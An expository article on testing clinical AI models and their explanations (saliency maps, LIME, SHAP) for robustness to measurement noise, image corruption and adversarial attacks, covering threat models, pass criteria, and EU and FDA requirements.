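# Robustness of AI explanations and of clinical models to errors and adversarial attacks

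## Clinical models, their inputs and their explanations

A clinical AI model is a computer program that takes data about a patient and returns an estimate, such as the probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Developers train it on past cases with known answers. Many models also display an explanation beside the estimate, either a heat map over the scan or a list of the patient's features with a score for each.

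A model's prediction and its explanation both depend on the input, and clinical inputs are rarely clean. Electrodes slip, laboratories lose samples, scanners differ between hospitals, and someone can deliberately alter a file. Any such change to a model's input, accidental or deliberate, is a perturbation. A model is robust to a stated set of perturbations if they cause little change in its output or little loss of performance. The explanation needs to be tested separately because it can change even when the prediction does not.

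### Inputs and outputs

The model receives an image as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for greyscale images and three for colour. Software usually resizes the image and rescales its brightness first. The model returns a label, a probability or a grade, such as the severity of diabetic retinopathy in a photograph of the retina.

A physiological signal is a measurement repeated over time. An electrocardiogram, for example, records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltages from several electrodes, often with hundreds of values per second. A model can use this series to classify the heart rhythm, estimate the probability of a disease or, at the bedside, trigger an alarm.

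Health records supply tables with one row per patient and one column per feature. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a public table with 1,189 rows from five hospital systems and 11 features, including age, cholesterol, type of chest pain and maximum heart rate. Their model returns the probability of coronary artery disease. One column holds the resting electrocardiogram, reduced to a code of 0, 1 or 2. The same tracing can therefore enter one model as thousands of voltages and another as a single digit, so it is worth testing the first model with electrical noise and the second with a wrong code.

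Clinical text includes notes, letters, reports and the questions people ask a language model. Some text models return a label or a probability, but a language model returns text, often an answer with reasons. Two differently worded answers can recommend the same drug, so a tester needs a rule for deciding whether two outputs agree.

### AUC and calibration

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure for models that return a probability. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who later had a heart attack, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who did not. Pairing each patient who had a heart attack with each who did not gives six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly. It gets the sixth wrong because it gave 0.3 to the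 patient who had a heart attack and 0.5 to the one who did not. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among 100 patients to whom the model gives a risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. If 40 do, the predicted risk is half what it should be. AUC does not reflect this error. Halving every risk in the five-patient example leaves the patients in the same order, so the AUC is still 0.83. A laboratory instrument that reads uniformly low can similarly preserve the ranking but put patients near a treatment threshold on the wrong side of it.

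Neither measure shows what evidence a prediction rests on. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, describe models for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung, that relied on the chest drain used to treat it, which was visible in the image. Such a model performs well in tests but fails on untreated patients. A main purpose of explanations is to expose such shortcuts.

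### Explanations from gradients

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature or pixel a score for its influence on one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map, also called a saliency map.

The plain gradient is the simplest of these methods. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, in which the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear model approximates it close to any one image. The weights of that linear model are the derivatives ∂S/∂xᵢ of the class score S with respect to each pixel xᵢ. The software runs the image through the network, computes these derivatives in a single backward pass, and takes their absolute values (in colour images, the largest across the three colour channels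 at each pixel). The brighter a pixel is in the resulting map, the more a tiny change to it would move the score.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. A gradient explanation would likewise omit a blood value so extreme that the predicted risk had already levelled off.

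Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, typically a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in input gives 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Software replaces the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. They advise checking the total, which takes almost no computation, and adding steps if it is off.

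The choice of baseline deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A pixel equal to its baseline value receives zero attribution, because the first factor in the formula is zero. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline tends to leave little attribution for the dark band of a pneumothorax, even when the prediction depends heavily on it.

Gradients have another weakness. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for the eye. The network classified every picture on the way correctly, yet the derivatives at a single pixel swung widely. SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the image, computes the gradient map, repeats this n times and averages:

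M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

Smilkov and colleagues found that maps looked best with noise of 10–20% of the image's brightness range, and that using more than 50 samples changed little. They judged the maps by eye because no ground truth existed, so a tidier map is not necessarily more accurate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes that averaging makes the attribution slightly less local.

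Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. It suits convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image and store the responses in grids called feature maps. The calculation usually uses the last convolutional layer:

1. For each feature map Aᵏ, compute the derivative of the class score y with respect to every cell and take the mean over the Z cells: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
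2. Multiply each map by its weight αₖ, add the maps up and set negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
3. Stretch the result to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM computes each cell of its map as a weighted sum of feature map values and sets negative sums to zero. If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −1, a cell where they hold 3 and 1 gets 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and lights up. A cell where they hold 1 and 2 gets 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which the map shows as zero. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because those cells probably belong to other classes and including them makes the maps worse at locating objects. A Grad-CAM map for "malignant" therefore cannot show a finding that lowered the malignancy score. The map is also coarse. In two of the networks the researchers used, it is 14 × 14, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels on an image 224 pixels wide, and the smooth blob on the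 screen gets its shape largely from enlarging the map.

### Explanations from outputs alone

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the model's internals. It fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated one near a single case. For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs each copy through the model. It then fits the linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using at most K patches. Copies closer to the original get more weight, with a copy at distance D weighted by exp(−D²/σ²). The fitted coefficients are the explanation. The paper illustrates the idea with a flu prediction that uses symptoms instead of patches, where sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis and the absence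 of fatigue counts against it.

The width σ determines what counts as near, and the developer picks it by rule of thumb. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no faithful linear explanation may exist. Some behaviour also cannot be described with the features the explanation uses. For example, no selection of image patches can explain why a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro".

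SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the prediction as the payoff. Write f(S) for the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known, and F for the set of all features. The score of feature i, its Shapley value, is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

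The first bracket is a weight. It is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what feature i adds once the features in S are known. For example, suppose a model uses two features, A and B, and the predicted risk is 0.10 with neither known, 0.20 with A alone, 0.16 with B alone and 0.40 with both.

| Order in which the features become known | Added by A | Added by B |
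|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24 | 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.06 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between the base value of 0.10 and the prediction of 0.40. Clinical software shows such values as bars. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%, with +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. These values reflect associations inside the model, so lowering the patient's blood pressure would not necessarily lower the risk by four points.

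The averaging also hides the interaction between A and B. On their own, A adds 0.10 and B adds 0.06. The remaining 0.14 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule splits it equally, giving scores of 0.17 for A and 0.13 for B. A different model with no interaction, which gave 0.27 with A alone and 0.23 with B alone, would produce the same scores for this patient.

Most models will not run with a feature left out, so when SHAP treats a feature as unknown, the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the outputs. It can take those values from patients who resemble this one in the known features, or from all patients. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, report that the most widely used SHAP package uses all patients, which is easier to estimate but can create impossible patients,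 such as a pregnant man when pregnancy is known and sex is not. People often prefer SHAP because Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values satisfy a short list of reasonable axioms. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, however, the proof takes the treatment of unknown features as given, so two correct SHAP calculations can disagree if they fill the gaps differently.

Eleven features have 2,048 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, so evaluating every subset soon becomes impractical. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, makes a further approximation by evaluating only a sample of subsets and estimating the scores by weighted regression. Two runs can therefore differ slightly.

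Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may define a variable's contribution differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, the smaller value, which determines the minimum. The Shapley rule attributes half of the output to each variable.

### Robust, stable, faithful

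Researchers test explanations far less than they test predictions. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021. Of the 490 studies that used end-to-end deep learning, 179 included explanations, and only one formally measured their quality. Testing explanations is difficult partly because people treat three separate questions as one.

| Question | What the tester compares | Example of a failure |
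|---|---|---|
| Is the prediction robust? | The prediction before and after a perturbation | Faint noise turns "benign" into "malignant" |
| Is the explanation stable? | One explanation with another, after a rerun, a retraining or a slight change of input | The heat map jumps to the other lung while the prediction stays the same |
| Is the explanation faithful? | The explanation with what the model actually uses | The map marks the lung, but the prediction depends on the chest drain |

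A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. In the SmoothGrad experiment, the predictions were robust even though the gradients used to explain them fluctuated. Those gradients were still correct derivatives of the network at each point, so it would be wrong to call them unfaithful. Stability is also not always desirable, because a faithful explanation has to change when a perturbation makes the model rely on different evidence.

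Suppose explanation software produced the same heat map, highlighting the lower right lung, for every chest X-ray. Rerunning the software, adding noise to the image or retraining the model would not change the map, so it would get a perfect stability score on any similarity measure. But the map would also be the same for healthy and sick patients, and for a model that had learned nothing. In Günther and colleagues' formal account of this defect, an explanation carries information only if it rules out some of the models that could have produced the prediction, and an explanation that ignores the model rules out none.

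*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) describes a test that detects this. The test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, all together, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer at a time, and compares the new map with the old. For a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation, as they should. The fixed patch would not change. Durak and colleagues report that the maps of several widely used methods also changed little, apparently because they depended more on edges and textures in the image than on anything the network had learned. A map can pass the test and still misrepresent the weights, since the test only checks whether the map responds to them.

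The usual way to test an explanation's faithfulness directly is to remove the parts of the input it marks as important and measure how far the model's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall simply because an image with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a similar test on clinical text, in which Afolabi and colleagues delete a language model's stated reasoning steps one at a time and count a step as causal only if deleting it changes the prediction. The review warns that a changed output does not prove the original explanation faithful.

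Clinicians are most likely to judge an explanation by whether it looks right. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) calls this plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how far an explanation convinces its reader. The fixed patch would be plausible for every patient whose pneumonia was in the lower right lung. Overlap with a radiologist's outline has the same limit as evidence. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), a small study with one set of tumour MRI scans and one network, recommends reporting that overlap separately from faithfulness. A known bias in those scans lets a model classify the tumour from information outside it, so a heat map can highlight the tumour while the prediction depends on something else.

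## Choosing what to test against and what counts as a pass

No model is robust to everything, so the result of a robustness test depends on what the tester chose to include. A tester who sees the results first can usually find a noise level at which the model passes. The tester should therefore write a specification before running any tests, listing the perturbations and their sizes, the attackers considered, the measures, and the worst result that still counts as a pass.

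### What can go wrong from capture to use

Some software flags chest X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax so that a radiologist reads them first. To decide which errors to test it against, a tester can start by following one image through the hospital. The patient may lie at an angle, a portable machine may underexpose the image, and the archive may compress the file before the software shrinks it to the size the model accepts. Other problems start earlier, for example if the radiologists who labelled the training images disagreed about small pneumothoraces.

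Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) provide a checklist for this step in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*. They searched three databases in March 2023, along with other sources, and included 274 records. From these they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, model type, data type and kind of robustness, so one record can count several times. They sorted the kinds of robustness into eight concepts.

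| Stage | Concept | Example from the reviewed studies |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data | Input perturbations | Noise, blur, rotation or compression of an image |
| | Missing data | Random gaps, or a feature absent for every patient |
| | Label noise | Treatment decisions used as labels in place of diagnoses |
| | Imbalanced data | Deaths from COVID-19 making up only 11% of cases |
| Developing the model | Feature extraction and selection | Texture features that vary with ultrasound contrast |
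| | Model specification and learning | Performance that depends on training settings |
| Validating and using the model | External data and domain shift | A different CT scanner or radiation dose |
| | Adversarial attacks | Words replaced in clinical notes |

An adversarial attack deliberately alters an input, usually very slightly, to change the model's output in the way the attacker wants. The other seven concepts mostly cover accidents and ordinary variation.

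Researchers studied these concepts very unevenly. Input perturbations account for 27% of the combinations and imbalanced data for 3%. Adversarial attacks appear in 22% of the combinations that use images and 7% of those that use physiological signals, and only with deep learning. None of the 198 combinations (out of 526) that used linear regression or other conventional methods, such as decision trees, tested a deliberate attack, although someone who can edit a laboratory value can attack a decision tree too. Researchers studied missing data mainly in clinical tables, where it makes up 20% of the combinations, and much less in images and signals, although signals can also have gaps, for example when an electrode falls off during a recording.

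The review barely covers clinical text, with only one study that attacked notes. It contains no foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, and when Balendran and colleagues searched again in October 2024, they found only two eligible studies. The review also has no separate concept for explanations. The closest is model specification and learning, whose definition mentions variability in interpreting a model.

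These percentages measure how often researchers studied a problem, not how well the models did. They also depend on the review's search, which relied mostly on the words "robust", "noise" and "perturbation" and so may have missed work on explanations, which often uses the word "stability". The reviewers also excluded papers that only proposed a new attack. A gap in the review is therefore a good reason to run a test, but it does not prove that nobody has run one.

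### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, wants and can change. For the pneumothorax software, the attacker might be a hospital employee who can edit files in the image archive and wants a healthy patient's scan flagged to support a false insurance claim. The employee can run the software repeatedly but has no copy of the model, so the attack has to rely on the model's outputs alone. This is called a black-box attack. If the employee could download the model and inspect its internals, they could attempt a white-box attack, which is usually more effective. Passing a black-box test is therefore weak evidence that the software would withstand an attacker who has the model.

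In *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers' threat models state their assumptions about where the device will be used. In its example, the manufacturer assumes that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop or replay the data passing through it. For a clinical model, each of these actions is a different test. An attacker could add faint noise to an X-ray, stop it from arriving, or present last week's X-ray as today's. Because the replayed image is genuine, a model that resists every small change to its pixels can still give the wrong answer for today's patient.

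The threat model should also cover the period before the software reaches the hospital. The FDA asks manufacturers to include risks from suppliers, manufacturing and updates. For an AI model, one such risk is poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data so that the trained model fails in a chosen way. Tests that perturb only the finished model's inputs do not cover this risk.

Sources differ on how seriously to take such attackers. Balendran and colleagues write that adversarial attacks do not occur in real clinical settings, because developers and testers usually create them. The FDA says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It tells manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, and warns that exploitation tends to get easier over a device's life. The two positions are compatible, since a device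 may stay in use for years and attacks could begin in that time. But the FDA's approach is the safer basis for a test, because a count of past incidents would miss any that nobody detected.

### Choosing perturbations and their sizes

The size of an accidental perturbation should be based on measurement wherever possible. A laboratory can analyse the same blood sample repeatedly and use the spread of results as the noise level for that test. A hospital can look up the compression setting of its image archive. Several sizes are worth testing, including some beyond the normal range, because a test at one size cannot show whether performance declines gradually or collapses just past that size.

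For deliberate changes, the tester sets a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. With a budget of 2/255, each pixel can change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range, which is two steps in an image with 256 grey levels. Many X-ray files have 4,096 levels, so the same budget is about 32 steps. The specification should therefore include the scale. It should also include the point in the software where the change is made. A tester who adds noise to the shrunken image just before the model reads it assumes an attacker can do the same. The employee in the example can only edit the archived file, and shrinking the image afterwards may average out much of the noise.

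The perturbation must not change the correct answer. A pneumothorax often shows as a thin line at the edge of the lung, and enough blur erases it. A model that then reports no pneumothorax is missing evidence that a radiologist would also lack. Before the main test, a radiologist should read a sample of the perturbed images without seeing the originals, and the tester should reduce any perturbation that hides the finding. Software that must handle such images needs a separate test of whether it rejects them as unreadable.

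### Measures that disagree

Suppose a model detects pneumothorax in all ten affected patients when the images are clean. The tester then applies noise, blur, rotation, compression and low exposure separately, and each makes the model miss a different patient. Sensitivity, the share of affected patients whom the model detects, is 90% under every perturbation, so the average and the worst result are both 90%. But five of the ten patients can each be missed under one of the perturbations, so if an attacker can choose the perturbation for each patient, sensitivity falls to 50%.

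Average accuracy across perturbations is the right measure of robustness to accidental errors, provided the tester weights each perturbation by how often it occurs. For deliberate attacks, the right measure is accuracy under the worst perturbation for each patient. If a report gives only "accuracy under perturbation", readers can't tell which of the two it is.

An overall figure can also hide poor performance in one group of patients. Suppose 10% of the patients with a pneumothorax come from a ward with a portable machine, and low exposure cuts sensitivity among them from 90% to 60%. If sensitivity stays at 90% for everyone else, the overall figure falls by only three points, to 87%. The specification should name the groups in advance, since a tester who searches many groups afterwards will find poor results in some of them by chance.

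Calibration can also fail without any change in the AUC, as in the earlier five-patient example with halved risks. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 0.2, halving lowers the prediction for one patient who later had a heart attack from 0.3 to 0.15, so that patient goes untreated. The tester should therefore report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the clinic will use, as well as AUC and calibration. Specificity is the share of unaffected patients whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. The threshold must stay fixed during the test, because readjusting it on the perturbed data can hide the failure.

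None of these measures covers the explanation. If the software displays a heat map, the specification needs a separate limit on how much the map may change while the prediction stays the same.

### From clinical harm to a limit

A limit such as "accuracy may fall by at most 5%" is easy to write but has no clinical meaning. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, note that a diagnostic model's validity and usefulness depend on how common the disease is, the threshold, calibration and the consequences of both kinds of error. A limit on sensitivity can take these into account if the tester converts it into missed cases:

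additional missed cases per 1,000 patients = 1,000 × prevalence × fall in sensitivity

Suppose 5% of the patients in the X-ray example have a pneumothorax, or 50 in every 1,000. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software misses 5 of them. If blur reduces sensitivity to 84%, the software misses 8, which is 3 more per 1,000 patients. The same drop in sensitivity would add 0.6 missed cases per 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 1%, and 12 at a prevalence of 20%.

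The same calculation can also start from the number of extra missed cases and give the largest acceptable fall. If the clinicians responsible will accept one additional missed case per 1,000 blurred images, that fall is 1 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.02, or two percentage points. Their decision should depend on what happens to a missed patient. A miss means a delay if a radiologist reads every image anyway, but if nobody reads the unflagged images, the patient may go home with a collapsed lung, so the limit should be much stricter.

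The total harm from accidental errors depends on how often they occur. If one image in ten is blurred, the 3 additional missed cases per 1,000 blurred images become 0.3 per 1,000 images overall. The tester should not scale down the harm from attacks in this way, because an attacker decides how often they happen and to whom.

False alarms need a separate limit, because a model could otherwise pass by flagging more images whenever image quality is poor. Out of every 1,000 patients, 950 have no pneumothorax. The software wrongly flags 95 of them at a specificity of 90% and 114 at 88%. The 19 extra false alarms push other patients down the radiologist's list.

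The test must also be large enough to show whether the model passes. Suppose the tester runs clean and blurred versions of images from 200 patients with a pneumothorax, and blur causes four new misses and no new detections. Measured sensitivity falls by two points, exactly the limit, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5 points. A sensible rule requires the upper end of the interval to be within the limit, so this model fails or needs a larger test. Even if blur changed no results, the test would need about 150 affected patients to put a one-sided 95% upper bound at two points. At a prevalence of 5%, finding them means screening about 3,000 patients. Many tests are too small to show that a model meets a strict limit, so finding "no significant difference" in a small test does not count as a pass.

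### What the law and official guidance ask for

The main EU legal text on robustness is Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and if device law requires an independent body to assess that device. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their performance, with measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate.

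Article 15 sets no numerical limit for any of this. Manufacturers must declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article does not mention explanations, so it does not require anyone to test their stability. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The practical difficulty for testers is turning "appropriate" into a number, which the manufacturer must then justify.

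Article 15 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July 2026, applies it from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also lets the Commission limit individual AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Guidelines on applying the AI Act and product law together are due by 1 August 2027.

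The US FDA issued its final cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" to have processes that give reasonable assurance of security. The FDA recommends that manufacturers submit a threat model, a risk assessment and their own acceptance criteria. Its list of documents for the security report does not include a test of a model's explanations.

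The FDA's guidance written specifically for AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft as of July 2026. It was labelled "Not for implementation", and the FDA had placed the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its list of planned guidance. The law firm Hunton summarises the threats in the draft in *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. They include poisoning, inputs crafted to deceive the model, model theft, data leaks and performance drift, but not manipulated explanations.

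The draft may matter before it becomes final. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, from another law firm, Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in FDA questions about data poisoning and control of data, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. This is one firm's experience with its clients, but it suggests a manufacturer should have a threat model ready even for a device that never goes online.

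## Noisy measurements, degraded images and wrong labels

Testing a model against accidental errors usually means keeping the model fixed, adding an error of known size to clean test data and measuring performance again. The difficult part is choosing an error that resembles those the hospital's equipment and staff produce.

### Measurement error in a table

Suppose a model predicts strokes from blood pressure. During development, nurses averaged several readings per patient under standard conditions, as is often done in research studies. In everyday use, a nurse takes one reading, which contains more random error. Assume that the development readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, both among patients who have a stroke and among those who do not. The group means differ by 20 mmHg, and the groups are equally common.

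With equal spread in both groups, the AUC is

AUC = Φ(d / √(2s²))

where d is the difference between the means, s is the standard deviation within each group, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The development readings give Φ(20/√800) = 0.760. Variances of independent errors add up, so new error with a standard deviation of 10 raises the variance within each group from 400 to 500. The AUC falls to Φ(20/√1000) = 0.736.

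The fall of 0.024 is small, but the noise also makes the predicted risks too extreme. The log-odds of a stroke, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise by d/s² for every mmHg above the midpoint between the two means. The model learns a slope of 20/400 = 0.05 from the development data and still applies it to the noisier readings, for which the correct slope is 20/500 = 0.04. For a reading 40 mmHg above the midpoint, it predicts a risk of 88% (log-odds of 2) when the correct risk is 83% (log-odds of 1.6). For a reading 40 mmHg below the midpoint, it predicts 12% when the correct risk is 17%.

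The ratio 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. Other changes in measurement leave different traces:

| Readings in use | AUC | Calibration slope | Predicted risk at 40 above the midpoint | Correct risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in development | 0.760 | 1 | 88% | 88% |
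| New random error, standard deviation 10 | 0.736 | 0.8 | 88% | 83% |
| Every reading 10 too high | 0.760 | 1 | 88% | 82% |
| Random error in development only | 0.760 | 1.25 | 83% | 88% |

A monitor that reads 10 mmHg too high leaves both the AUC and the slope unchanged, although the model overestimates everyone's risk. The tester therefore also needs to compare the average predicted risk with the observed frequency. In the last row, the hospital uses better monitors than the developers had, which improves the ranking but leaves the predictions too close to the average risk.

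*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) shows that measurement error causes miscalibration when the amount of error differs between a model's development and its use. A model developed and used with equally noisy readings has a lower AUC but a calibration slope of 1. In the paper's simulations, the error's standard deviation ranged from half to twice that of the predictor, which is more error than in the blood-pressure example. When readings became less precise and nothing else changed, the average AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the median slope was 0.38.

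The simulations also included errors that differ between patients with and without the outcome. This can happen when doctors measure more carefully in patients they already suspect are ill. In one scenario, the AUC rose from 0.66 in development to 0.71 in use, which a tester who looked only at the AUC would have recorded as an improvement, but the median slope was 1.86.

### Errors in real clinical data

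*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists some of the many reasons measurements differ between hospitals, including test kits from different manufacturers, the timing of a measurement, and findings that depend on the clinician's experience. In *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models*, Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of such differences using existing data on ovarian tumours, inherited cancer risk and early pregnancy. In nine examples, they replaced one predictor with another version of the same measurement for the same patients. The calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67, while the AUC rose or fell by at most 0.08.

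Both extreme slopes came from swapping blood and urine measurements of a pregnancy hormone in only 75 patients. The slope of 0.50 has a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.91, so it is very imprecise. The ovarian tumour model, tested on 5,914 women, gives a more convincing example. It used the diameter of the tumour's solid part, and users had to enter anything above 50 mm as 50. When the researchers simulated a user who forgets this cap, the AUC fell by less than 0.01, but the slope fell to 0.71, which means the predicted risks were considerably too extreme.

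Testers can take the size of the added error from published accuracy studies. Ma, Coopergard and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Exercise-Related Glycemic Events in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested models that use a wearable glucose sensor to predict low and high blood sugar around exercise. Earlier research had put the sensor's average error during exercise at up to 15%. The team added normally distributed noise with standard deviations of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of each reading. The average absolute size of such noise is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the 20% setting corresponds to an average error of 16%. Using the published 15% as the standard deviation would produce an average error of only about 12%, making the simulated sensor too accurate.

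At the 20% setting, the AUC fell by less than 0.12 for seven of the eight outcomes. For severe high blood sugar during exercise, it fell by 0.216, to below 0.78. Ma and colleagues call the models resilient to noisy input. That is generous, because 16% is barely more than the documented error and one of the eight models lost more than 40% of its advantage over guessing. They also added the noise to each reading independently, but a sensor under pressure can read low several times in a row, and averaging readings does not remove that kind of error. *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson's disease* notes the same limit in its noise test, which it calls a first-order probe because real errors in the video measurements depend on the patient's pose.

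For coded entries, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis, the tester can flip a share of the values. *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines* describes adding random and non-random errors of this kind to records from All of Us, a US research database. Accuracy and AUC always fell as errors increased, both with logistic regression and with more complex models. Errors in minor variables also reduced performance, so perturbing only the most important variables is not enough.

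Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, turn this into a procedure for a hospital that has not yet collected its own data. The tester picks a predictor that staff will measure differently and writes the new reading as

W = ψ + θX + ε

where X is the old reading, ψ a constant shift, θ a proportional change and ε random error. Studies that compare the two ways of measuring supply plausible values, and the tester simulates the model's performance across that range. In their example, a diabetes model would receive a body mass index calculated from self-reported height and weight. The AUC barely changed, but in extreme scenarios the predicted risks were about 1.5 times the observed ones. Since the average predicted risk was only around 1%, they judged that few clinical decisions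 would change.

### Corrupted images

Researchers have built image benchmarks that apply standard corruptions to public test sets. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) covers 12 datasets and nine kinds of imaging. JPEG compression and pixelation apply to every dataset, and the other corruptions depend on the type of imaging. Microscope slides get air bubbles and stain deposits, skin photographs get dark corners and camera text, and ultrasound images get speckle, a grainy interference. Each corruption has five severity levels.

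The score starts from the balanced error, which is 1 minus the average accuracy across classes, so that a common class cannot dominate. For one corruption c, the relative balanced error is

rBE = Σₛ (Eₛ − E_clean) / Σₛ (Aₛ − A_clean)

where E is the model's balanced error, A is that of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick, and s runs over the five severity levels. Di Salvo and colleagues then average over corruptions and multiply by 100. A score of 50 means roughly that the model loses half as much accuracy as AlexNet.

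| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean images (%) | Balanced accuracy, corrupted images (%) | Relative balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 59.9 |

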